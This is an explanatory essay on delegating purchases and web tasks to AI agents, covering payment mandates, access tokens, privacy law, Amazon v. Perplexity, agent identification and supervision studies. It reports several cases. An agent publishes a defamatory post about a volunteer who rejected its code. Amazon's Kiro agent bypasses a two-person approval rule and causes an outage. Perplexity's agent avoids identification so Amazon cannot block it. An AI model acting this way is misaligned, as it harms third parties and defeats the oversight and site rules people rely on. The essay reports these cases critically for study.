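Long tasks make it harder for an agent to keep to a limit. One of the pressures in *AuthorizationBench* is so much material that the agent loses track of an early detail, which may be the limit itself. An agent may also understand a limit and still break it. *DelegationBench* cites research in which agents recognised a command as dangerous when asked directly, but still carried out risky actions during a task. Asking an agent "do you understand that you mustn't spend more than £250?" therefore gives little assurance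 that it won't.

A limit is more reliable when something outside the model enforces it. A prepaid card with £250 on it will decline a £265 room however the agent interpreted the request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a more general check that compares each operation with the task the user set, including details such as amounts, addresses and dates. If an operation departs from the task, whether through a misunderstanding or an attack, the system asks the user for permission.

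Such a check still depends on what the user wrote. It can compare a £265 charge with a limit of £250, but not with an instruction like "not too expensive".

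## Giving access to accounts, data and money

An agent can do anything its access allows, whatever the request says, so the user also has to decide how much access to give. The table lists five ways to give access, roughly from broadest to narrowest.

| Form of access | What the agent could do by mistake | How the user takes it back |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-in browser | Almost anything the user can do, on every site where they are signed in | Stop the agent, then sign out of the sites |
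| Shared password | Almost anything on one account, including changing its settings | Change the password and sign out all other devices |
| Limited access token | Only the kinds of action the user approved, but on everything they cover | Remove the agent from the account's list of connected apps |
| Virtual card with a cap | Buy the wrong thing, up to the cap | Freeze or delete the card |
| Signed payment mandate | Buy something that fits the limits but isn't what the user wanted | Let it expire, or cancel it if the agent's software allows |

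Cards and mandates cover only payment, so an agent that pays with one may still need a browser session or a token to reach the user's account.

### Browsers, passwords and tokens

When someone logs in to a site, the site gives their browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies them in every later request. An agent using that browser sends the same cookie, so the site generally treats its clicks as the user's. If the user is also signed in to their email and bank, an agent booking a hotel room can open those too. Some sites ask for the password again before a risky step such as adding a new payee, but many will accept an order on a saved card without it. The user can easily reduce the risk by giving the agent a separate browser profile that is signed in only to the booking site. Some agents use a browser on the provider's computers, where closing the window may leave the session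 open. The user then has to sign out through the site's security settings.

Anyone who has an account's password can log in to that account from any computer, and on many sites can lock the owner out by changing the password. The email password is the worst one to share, because most sites send password-reset links by email. Changing a password doesn't always end sessions that are already open, so it's safer to sign out other devices as well.

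An access token lets an agent use an account without the user's password. Most services issue tokens through OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users approve an app's access to their calendar. The agent's software sends the user to the calendar service's own page, where the user logs in and sees a list of requested permissions, called scopes. If the user agrees, the service issues a token, a string of characters that the software sends with each request. A token for reading the calendar won't work for deleting events. Tokens often expire within hours, but the service may let the software renew them, so access can continue until the user removes it.

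OAuth scopes limit which kinds of action a tool can take, but not what they are for. A tool given permission to read email so it can find a hotel confirmation can also read a letter from the user's doctor. Revoking a token doesn't delete data the provider has already copied. Many booking sites don't offer suitable tokens, so users go back to giving the tool a logged-in browser.

A virtual card is an extra card number from a bank or payment company, with a spending cap and sometimes a restriction to one shop. An AI tool using a card with a £250 cap could still book a £240 room for the wrong weekend. Freezing the card stops new payments but doesn't cancel the booking or subscription, so the user may still owe the money.

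### How a signed mandate records what the user allowed

A mandate can also specify what the agent may buy, from whom and until when. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes a shopper who tells an agent to buy a jacket in a particular colour if its price falls below a threshold. The shopper may be asleep when the agent buys it, so the shop and the payment company need proof that the shopper agreed.

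Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides that proof with two digital records, cryptographically signed so that any later change can be detected. The shop receives a checkout mandate, which specifies what the agent may buy. The payment companies receive a payment mandate, which specifies how much the agent may pay, and to whom. Each begins as an "open" mandate, which sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found, and ends as a "closed" one, which authorises a single finalised purchase.

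AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the steps for a purchase while the user is away:

1. The agent turns the user's request into limits and drafts the open mandates.
2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that no language model controls, shows the limits to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar check.
3. The trusted surface signs the open mandates. They include the agent's public key, so no other software can use them.
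4. The agent finds the item, and the shop produces a signed checkout with the exact goods and price.
5. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a digital fingerprint of that checkout, which ties the payment to those goods.
6. The company that holds the user's card details, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with the user's limits and releases a payment token for that purchase.
7. The shop compares the goods with the limits, the payment goes through and the agent receives signed receipts.

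A user who is present approves the final basket directly, so the open mandates are unnecessary. If a shop can't tell whether its offer meets the limits, it can ask the user to come back and decide. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, requires ordinary, predictable code to make all these checks, so they don't depend on how a language model interprets the limits.

In the documentation's example, a user wants a pair of limited-edition gold trainers. The open mandates allow one pair in a women's size 9, from one named shop, for at most $200, and expire an hour after signing. The agent finds the trainers for $199 and buys them. The checks would have stopped it from spending more than $200, buying two pairs, using another shop or buying after the hour was up.

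The same method would only partly protect the friends going to Ghent. Their mandate could specify a two-bed room for 11 to 13 June, a maximum price of £250 and an expiry time of six o'clock that evening. The standard limits cover goods, sellers, amounts, payment methods, dates and repeat payments, but not cancellation terms. The agent could therefore buy a non-refundable room for £240 without breaking the mandate, unless the hotel sells its refundable rate as a separate item. Companies can define other kinds of limit, but anyone checking a mandate must refuse it if they don't recognise one of its limits.

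Repeat payments need more care. A $200 limit on each of twelve monthly payments still allows $2,400 in total. AP2 lets the user add an overall budget. A $1,000 budget, for example, would allow only five payments of $200.

AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. A malicious page might still steer the agent to a poor product, but the loss should stay within the user's limits. However, an agent might try to use the same mandate twice. The agent's own software must prevent this, while payment companies may reject the duplicate but don't have to. If neither stopped it, the user could be charged $400 despite setting a $200 limit.

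Revoking a mandate can be hard because the documentation recommends, but doesn't require, that agents let users manage active mandates. The specification also recommends the shortest expiry that leaves time for the task. A short expiry protects the user better than a cancel button because it works even if the agent doesn't have one.

Few shoppers can use any of this yet. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, reports that Google has donated AP2 to it and released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made without the user present. Lumar (2026), which checks websites' readiness for agents, dates the donation to April 2026. As of 28 July, it classed adoption as "early pilots", with many listed partners but no verified use in a live service outside Google. For now, a virtual card is more practical for most people.

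### Consent to a task that nobody can fully foresee

A mandate works because the user can state a price beforehand, but the user can't specify which personal data to share until it's known which sites the agent will open, what information those sites will require and what else will be on the screen.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in its own version, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. One click on "allow" before an open-ended task can hardly be specific or informed about everything that follows. The click may not be consent in the legal sense, and a provider can rely on other grounds for using personal data, such as needing it to perform a contract or having a legitimate interest that the user's interests and rights do not override.

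Two principles apply whichever legal ground the provider chooses. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation allows it to use only the data necessary for those purposes. For someone delegating a web task, both are probably more useful than consent, because they protect people who did not foresee what the agent would come across.

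Limits on what an agent can access depend on how narrowly the provider defines the agent's purpose. If the purpose is "booking this room", the agent has no reason to read old emails. If it is "helping with your daily life", almost anything could count as necessary. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) raised this problem in a January 2026 report on agents. The report's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that organisations may set purposes too broadly to cover everything an agent might do. They should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later.

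The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access an agent should start with. Some wanted users to choose the data and systems in advance, then grant more access once the agent had proved reliable. Others argued that an agent with more context learns faster and serves its user better. Both may be right, but users have a good reason to start with limited access, because they can add more later but can't take back what a provider has already seen.

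The law gives extra protection to sensitive "special category" data, such as information about health or religion, but an agent can infer it from ordinary requests. A request for a wheelchair-accessible room suggests a disability, and one for a kosher restaurant suggests a religion. The ICO doubts that explicit consent will work well as the legal basis for using this data unless people have a real choice, such as being able to use the service properly without sharing it.

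Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the ICO did not intend its report on agentic AI as guidance, but the regulator made clear that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. The ICO also considered it unsuitable to leave governance entirely to the public, who are unlikely to have the skills. In the ICO's *AI'll get that* (2026), executive director William Malcolm says people need assurance that their information is secure before they trust agents.

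Spain's data-protection agency, the AEPD, suggests in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026) that people should be able to give, change or withdraw consent while a task is running. They could set separate permissions for types of data, types of use and recipients, or keep lists of what they allow and forbid. The guide is for organisations and does not cover domestic use, but a private user could adopt much of it.

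In one of its examples, an organisation wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It can ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the list, which would expose everyone on it. A user can similarly tell an agent that Friday is free instead of connecting a calendar.

The AEPD also describes a "rule of 2" as a minimum safeguard for agents. Without human supervision, an agent may have at most two of the following: exposure to material from untrusted sources, access to sensitive information, and the power to act automatically. An agent that books hotels unsupervised in a browser logged in to all the user's accounts has all three. It has to read untrusted pages to find a hotel, but the user can sign out of email and banking or require their own approval for the payment. The Dutch regulator gave a similar warning that month about highly autonomous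 agents with broad access to a user's systems, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*.

A user can give real consent without foreseeing every page, provided they can foresee the kinds of data, the recipients and the purpose, and the agent stops when it needs something else. The friends could agree at the start to share one name, one email address and the travel dates. If the hotel then asks for a passport number, the agent has to ask them, and they must have a practical way to refuse, such as choosing another hotel. Too many questions would lead to consent fatigue, so the agent should ask about new kinds of data or new recipients, not about every new page.

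### What the provider sees and earns

Limiting what an agent can do doesn't equally limit what its provider can see. The model usually runs on the provider's computers, so booking a ticket to Leeds could send the provider a couple of dozen screenshots. A card with a spending cap limits how much the agent can spend, but it doesn't hide the home address on the checkout page from the provider.

The ICO expects general-purpose assistants to request access to people's messages, calendars, accounts and possibly identity documents. Gathering all this information in one place increases the risk of surveillance and data breaches. Most people won't build their own assistant, so they will have to trust a company with this information.

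On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several global technology companies, which it did not name, had intended to train AI models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools. The commission, which supervises many such companies for the whole EU, told them this would breach the GDPR, and they agreed not to do it. Someone who connects an inbox so that an agent can find a booking reference has not asked for their messages to be used to train a model. Purpose limitation is meant to prevent this kind of reuse.

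The provider may also earn money from the agent's choices. Suppose two hotels in Ghent meet all the friends' conditions. One costs £230 and pays the provider nothing, while the other costs £245 and pays it a 10% commission. If the agent chooses the more expensive one, the friends pay £15 more and the provider earns £24.50. Both rooms are under the £250 limit, so neither a capped card nor a payment mandate would reveal anything wrong.

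The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has proposed a standard for judging such conduct. W3C's *User Agents* (2026), published in October, covers software that deals with websites on a person's behalf, including browsers and AI agents. It sets out three duties to the user:

- **Protection** means keeping the user safe and revealing only the data that is needed, in line with the user's preferences.
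- **Honesty** means explaining clearly what the software is doing, including the sources it relied on, the actions it took and their results.
- **Loyalty** means putting the user's interests above those of the software's maker and everyone else, and not obstructing a user who wants to switch to a rival.

Under these duties a provider may take a commission, because W3C accepts that user agents can collect payment for their services. But the provider must still put the user's interests first, so choosing the £245 hotel for the commission would be disloyal. W3C's example of dishonesty is a browser that persuades people to enter account information and then quietly uses it for tracking or advertising.

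The duties don't bind any provider by themselves. W3C published them as a Group Note, which neither W3C nor its members endorse. Both do endorse W3C's *Privacy Principles*, which contains an earlier version of the duties. In W3C's *TAG Note explained* (2026), Sarven Capadisli argues that the duties follow from the relationship between software and user, however the software is built. That is a good moral argument, but a user with a complaint still needs a law or a contract to enforce the duties.

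Users can therefore look for real commitments in a provider's terms. For protection, the terms should state how long the provider keeps screenshots and messages, and whether it trains models on them. For honesty, the provider should promise a record of the agent's actions and disclose any payments from sellers. For loyalty, it should promise that these payments won't affect the agent's choices, and let users take their history and saved passwords elsewhere. A right to use data "to improve our services" doesn't meet these standards, because it could cover almost anything.

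Companies' conduct so far gives little reason to assume that they accept the duties. The companies in the Irish case dropped their plans after a regulator objected, and their commitments cover training, not commissions. OpenAI's chain of command, which puts the company's rules above the user's instructions, is also weaker than loyalty as W3C defines it. Many of those rules may protect users or other people, but the ranking alone doesn't guarantee that users come first when their interests conflict with the company's. A provider funded by subscriptions has less reason to steer purchases than one funded by commissions, though a company can collect both.

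## When websites and other people have not agreed

A user can agree to a task only on their own behalf. The site where an agent books a hotel may prohibit agents. If the agent searches the user's inbox for train times, it also reads other people's messages, such as a friend's explanation of why she can't walk far at the moment. The friend never agreed to show that message to a company's software. If the agent emails a stranger or posts a review, someone with no connection to the user has to deal with the result.

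The friend will probably never find out. But a large shop can block the agent and sue the company behind it, and Amazon has done both.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In July 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Comet runs on the user's own computer and fetches pages from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

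Before Comet came out, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant its own user-agent string, the text that identifies a browser to a website. A separate string would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and formally demanded that Perplexity stop, then sued in November 2025.

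Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and lets some victims sue. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* explains that she thought Amazon would probably win because the users had given the Assistant permission to enter their accounts but Amazon had not. She drew on a 2016 decision about a social network that collected data from Facebook with its users' permission. The court in that case held that the network also needed Facebook's permission once Facebook had objected.

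The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold on 17 March. The same court cancelled it on 4 August.

The appeals judges asked who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does so without authorisation, meaning a person, and the judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". Perplexity, as a company, can count as a person, but its servers exchanged data only with the user's computer, not with Amazon's. The judges therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access. Amazon had argued that it was harmed because the Assistant might not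 pick the best price or product, but the judges found this argument weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

### What the court left undecided

According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the court did not decide whether the access was unauthorised, whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss the CFAA requires, or whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. The court also left open whether a company that controls its agent more closely might count as the one accessing a site.

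The last question matters because many agents run in a browser on the provider's computers. Someone could ask either Comet or a cloud-based agent to buy a kettle from Amazon. With the cloud-based agent, the provider's computers contact Amazon directly, so the court's reasoning may not apply.

The ruling also leaves users in an awkward position, because the court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. If the user is the one who accessed the store, the user also agreed to those terms and may have broken them. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Losing an account seems a more realistic risk than a lawsuit. Wu notes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that Amazon's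 terms let it close the accounts of people who direct agents against its rules, though nothing in the court record suggests that it has closed any over the Assistant.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, as FindLaw reports. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse users who tried to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. An agent can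 therefore comply with the hacking law and still be useless at a shop that blocks it.

### The user's tools and the site's rules

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout. It went further in public, complaining that Amazon did not believe in people's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*.

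Wu puts this idea in legal terms. People who may enter an account keep that right whichever tool they use, so an agent on a user's errand should normally have the same permission as the user. It loses that permission if the provider starts using the visit for its own ends, for example if an agent sent to buy a kettle also copies the prices of 500 other kettles into the provider's database. Amazon can't see what the user asked for, which Wu admits is a difficulty, but it can examine the requests that reach its servers, and a lawsuit can uncover the rest. These checks would probably expose the copying, but they would be much less likely to expose a provider that steers purchases towards sellers who pay it a commission, because those requests look like ordinary shopping.

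Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an app that lists the restaurant's dishes in its shopfront better than it fits a helper in the customer's own browser. The same rule would also apply to Amazon, whose "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' sites.

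Sites do have interests that go beyond keeping out rivals:

- **Security.** Amazon's complaint, which Educated Guesswork quotes, warned that criminals could hijack Comet's agent to steal customers' data. Hijacking is a real danger with web agents, although the appeals judges did not find Amazon's security concerns convincing.
- **Load.** Agents can work in parallel, all day. If a person looks at five hotels before booking and an agent looks at forty, a thousand bookings cost the site 40,000 page views instead of 5,000.
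- **Advertising.** SiliconANGLE (2025) put lost advertising at the heart of the dispute, because targeted adverts are worth nothing if no human sees them.
- **Knowing who is there.** A shop that can't tell a customer from software will find it harder to spot fraud or recognise a regular.

A site can deal with the first two without banning agents. It can limit the number of requests from each account, whether a person or an agent makes them, and ask for fresh confirmation before a purchase. Advertising is harder because, although shoppers have no duty to look at adverts, a newspaper that earns nothing from agents' visits may have to charge all its readers.

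Goldman sees no easy answer. If the law backed every site's ban, people could get into serious legal trouble for failing to check whether a site allowed their software. But Amazon had said clearly that it did not want these visits, and it is hard to explain why the law should ignore that. Much may depend on how a site announces its ban. Few people read terms of service, so a ban that appears only there gives them little warning, whereas Muse users saw a message about the ban before they had bought anything.

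### How a site could check an agent

A digital signature is much harder to forge than a user-agent string, which is easy to fake because it is only text. The company that runs the agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its software signs each request with the secret key, and the site uses the public key to check that the request came from that company. Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents, supports a signature scheme called Web Bot Auth and says it will "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. That claims too much, because a signature shows who sent a request but not whether the sender means well or whether any user asked for it.

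*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for the heads of businesses and public services, therefore combines the signature with other checks. A site would run them on every request with real consequences, and if any failed, it would refuse the request and give a reason. The table applies them to the hotel in Ghent.

| Check | What the hotel would look for | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
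| Who sent this? | A valid signature from the company that runs the agent | The agent has misunderstood its user |
| What did the person allow? | A permission that covers this booking and has not expired or been cancelled | The permission doesn't mention refunds |
| The hotel's own limits | A price under the hotel's cap, and a fresh "are you sure?" to the guest before a non-refundable booking | The guest agrees without reading |
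| Receipt | A record for the guest of what the agent did, and a way to challenge it | The guest doesn't open it until June |

The second check needs permissions that another organisation's computers can read, such as signed payment mandates, an early example. Loosemore doubts that the same approach will necessarily work for benefits, health or housing. A computer can easily check a payment against a spending limit, but an instruction like "help me appeal against this decision" gives a council very little to check.

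Many agents will carry no evidence, and the hotel may mistake an agent running in the user's own browser for an ordinary guest. Loosemore advises organisations to treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human pressed the button. The hotel's limits and the receipt still work because they apply to the action, whoever takes it, so they also protect a guest who books the wrong weekend by hand.

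### Who bears the cost

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and manages their traffic, published an argument about agents on 5 November 2026, which Rijo (2026) summarises in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Cloudflare is mainly concerned with agents that run on a provider's computers, such as Muse. With these agents, the website sees the agent instead of the customer, but it still bears the cost when someone disputes an order or abuses a password, or when an agent reads an article without anyone seeing the adverts.

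Cloudflare's remedy is its "Intermediation Principle", under which users and sites should have the same relationship and the same security responsibilities whether or not an agent stands between them. A site should therefore be able to recognise a customer who comes through an agent and hold that customer accountable. One tool for this is a "Hashed User ID", a code that stands for one user of a shared agent. If one Muse user keeps making fake bookings, a hotel could block that user's code and still serve other Muse users.

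Cloudflare set out to list the problems that agents cause for sites, so the finding that sites bear nearly all the burden is less striking than it sounds. Users have problems too, such as closed accounts and hotel rooms booked for the wrong weekend. Cloudflare also sells sites the tools to manage agents. It predicted that sites will soon be unable to block agents because agents will make up most of their traffic, but it gave no figure for agents' current share.

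There is also less evidence of extra load than the warnings suggest. Loosemore found that AI was already adding to the work of some public services, but because people were using it to write, not because agents were acting alone. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. That is a heavy burden for the tax office, but some of those objections may have been justified and previously too much trouble to write.

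### The case against compulsory identification

If every agent must identify itself, sites can recognise and refuse agents, including those that compete with their own. Perplexity did not identify its agent for this reason. A site could also show agents higher prices or fewer choices, and the user might never know.

Enforcement tends to penalize honest agents. Loosemore's checklist includes the rule "No signature, no entry", but Loosemore accepts in the same briefing that many agents look exactly like their users. A site that applied the rule strictly would turn away agents that admit to being software and let in those that pose as people.

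Somebody also has to decide which signatures to trust. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts that signing is useful but objects to Cloudflare's programme for approved agents, which requires an application, compliance with its policies and a minimum volume of traffic. A large provider can easily meet those conditions, but someone who has written an agent for a blind parent probably can't.

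Identification can also reduce users' privacy. If a code like the Hashed User ID were the same on every site, sites could use it to link a person's visits. A different code for each site would prevent this and still let a hotel block one troublesome guest.

These objections are strongest when an agent only reads public pages, which people have long done without giving their names. They are weaker when the agent buys something or writes to someone, because another party then has to rely on what it does. A sensible rule might require agents to identify themselves only for such actions, and forbid sites from treating them worse merely for being agents. Without that protection, providers would have good reason to keep disguising their agents.

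### The volunteer who rejected an agent's code

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an AI agent operating under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code. Willison (2026) describes the change as a minor performance improvement, in answer to a request labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the change.

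The agent looked into Shambaugh's past work and personal information, then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent presented invented details as fact. It later apologised and carried on proposing changes to other projects.

The person running the agent came forward anonymously about a week later and called it a social experiment. By this account, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, then mostly left it alone. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had not read the attack before it went out, and kept the agent running for six more days.

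Nobody can verify that account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are one person's estimates, but some evidence supports them. The post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night.

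As a precaution, the operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual computer with its own accounts. This kept the agent from leaking the operator's data but did not protect Shambaugh. The agent's written instructions included a rule against being obnoxious, but also rules to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

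Other outsiders have suffered more practical harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 reported failures of AI agents. In one, Amazon's coding agent Kiro bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, cutting off people who had never dealt with the agent. The cases come from public collections of incidents, so they show what can happen but not how often. They do suggest that the user's approval may not protect other people, because the person approving an action may lose nothing if it hurts somebody else.

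### Disclosure and restraint

Shambaugh has called for rules that would require agents to identify themselves as AI, make operators liable for what their agents do, make agents traceable to their owners, and require platforms to enforce these rules. The first rule would have changed little in his own case, because he already knew he was dealing with an AI agent, but he had no person to complain to. He contrasts this with the website Ars Technica, whose reporter used AI while covering the story and published invented quotations attributed to him. The site and the reporter both admitted the mistake, and readers knew whom to blame.

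A platform that hosts code could make agents traceable without ending their owners' anonymity. It could require each automated account to have a human contact, keep that person's name private and pass on complaints. This would miss some agents, since anyone can run OpenClaw, the free software behind MJ Rathbun, on their own computer without registering. Platforms are still better placed than AI companies to enforce such a rule, because an agent has to go through a platform to reach most strangers, whichever model it uses.

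Users can show restraint before any rules require it. Matplotlib's policy works just as well for emails, reviews and complaints. A person should have read and understood anything an agent sends to someone who didn't ask for it. The agent can write the draft, but the user should decide whether to publish anything about a named person. An agent that is refused should also stop until the user has looked at the refusal. If a shop blocks the agent, the agent should tell the user instead of hiding what it is and trying again. The user can then buy the kettle themselves.

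## Choosing how closely to supervise

A user who reads every message before an agent sends it will stop some bad ones but lose much of the time that delegating saves. Requiring more approvals can even make supervision worse, because people tend to stop reading the requests.

### Five ways to supervise

A user can supervise an agent booking the hotel in Ghent in several ways. The agent could show an approval prompt before every action. It could instead write out a plan (search two sites, drop any room without free cancellation, book the cheapest one left) and wait for corrections. With standing rules, the user decides in advance that the agent may search freely, must ask before paying and may never open email. With automated review, a second model checks each action and lets it run, blocks it or refers it to the user. Or the agent can work without waiting for approval while the user watches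 the screen, ready to interrupt.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) compares agents by which of five roles each leaves to its user. An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any point. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read a log and press an emergency off-switch. Scales like this are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the same five roles, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

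| Way of supervising | Closest role | What the user still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Approver, but with far more prompts | Whether each step happens |
| Approving a plan | Collaborator if the user can edit the plan, consultant if they can only ask for changes | The route, before the agent starts |
| Standing rules | Approver | Which kinds of action need a prompt |
| Automated review | Approver if doubtful actions go to the user, nearly an observer if the model settles them | Whatever the model passes on |
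| Watching, with the power to interrupt | Collaborator if the user can take over, observer if they can only switch the agent off | When to step in |

Approving each action is the hardest role to classify. Feng and colleagues say that an agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, which suggests that the user's role is close to an operator's. But unlike an operator, who decides what to do next, a user who approves each action only accepts or rejects what the agent has decided, so more prompts don't necessarily give the user more control.

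Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is, so a provider could make even a very capable agent check with the user often. Users have had less choice in practice. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. Users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated review that they could hardly see or control. The 21 research systems they surveyed were more varied. Some accepted rules in ordinary language, and others predicted permissions from the user's request, but only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

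### A simulated day with 18 actions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three of these arrangements with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant handled email, a trip to the airport and the tidying up afterwards. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, posting publicly that the user was travelling and reading the user's bank transactions.

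One group approved every action. A second had a model review each action first. The third set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
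| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups. After adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything. It differed from the automated-review group by about 14 points, but after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

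The 53.9% for automated review is weak evidence of how well a model blocks overreach, because the model blocked nothing itself. It allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that were overreach, to the participants, who refused about half of the seven. The model was a good filter, since it spared participants eight prompts and let no overreach through, but it made only one set of decisions about 18 actions.

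Most of the standing rules still left participants to decide case by case. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand, and the other 15 ran automatically.

When the assistant asked, people with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Some difference is unsurprising, because participants who had chosen "never" no longer saw those prompts, which left more permissive participants to answer them. But the 133 approvals from people with standing rules were 54% of all the overreach in that group, so they would still have approved more if they had refused every action that the rules settled for them. Perhaps they felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk, although the study didn't test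 this.

For reading private data, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" as their rule, and 17 of those 23 agreed when the assistant asked to read their private messages. Choosing "never" would have prevented this without hindering any of that day's tasks, since none required private data. But participants set the rule without knowing what the tasks would require, and "never" is a strict rule for something they might need.

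The approvals were not all mistakes either, because people can welcome an action they never asked for. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and at least 84% of each group approved it. A traveller may also be glad that an agent suggested $12 insurance, and saying yes authorises the purchase. The percentages therefore measure how firmly each arrangement held people to the original request, not how much harm it prevented.

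Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group because it was too small. Of its 35 members, 19 came from this later round. Without them, the gap with the group that approved everything grows from 20 points to 25, so the extra recruits don't explain the result. But the whole study took about 11 minutes and involved no real money, and people might choose firmer rules after using an agent for a month.

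### Approval fatigue

Programmers who use AI agents may face dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people review them. Through a research company, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code, its coding agent. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers caught it 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's automated review, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

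Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts. The model's rate stayed the same. One would expect this approval fatigue from Bainbridge's account of people watching a machine that nearly always works.

People rarely caught what the model missed. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the model let through (5%), so 110 got past both. They caught 15% of the commands that the model blocked, which suggests that the commands the model missed were harder for people too.

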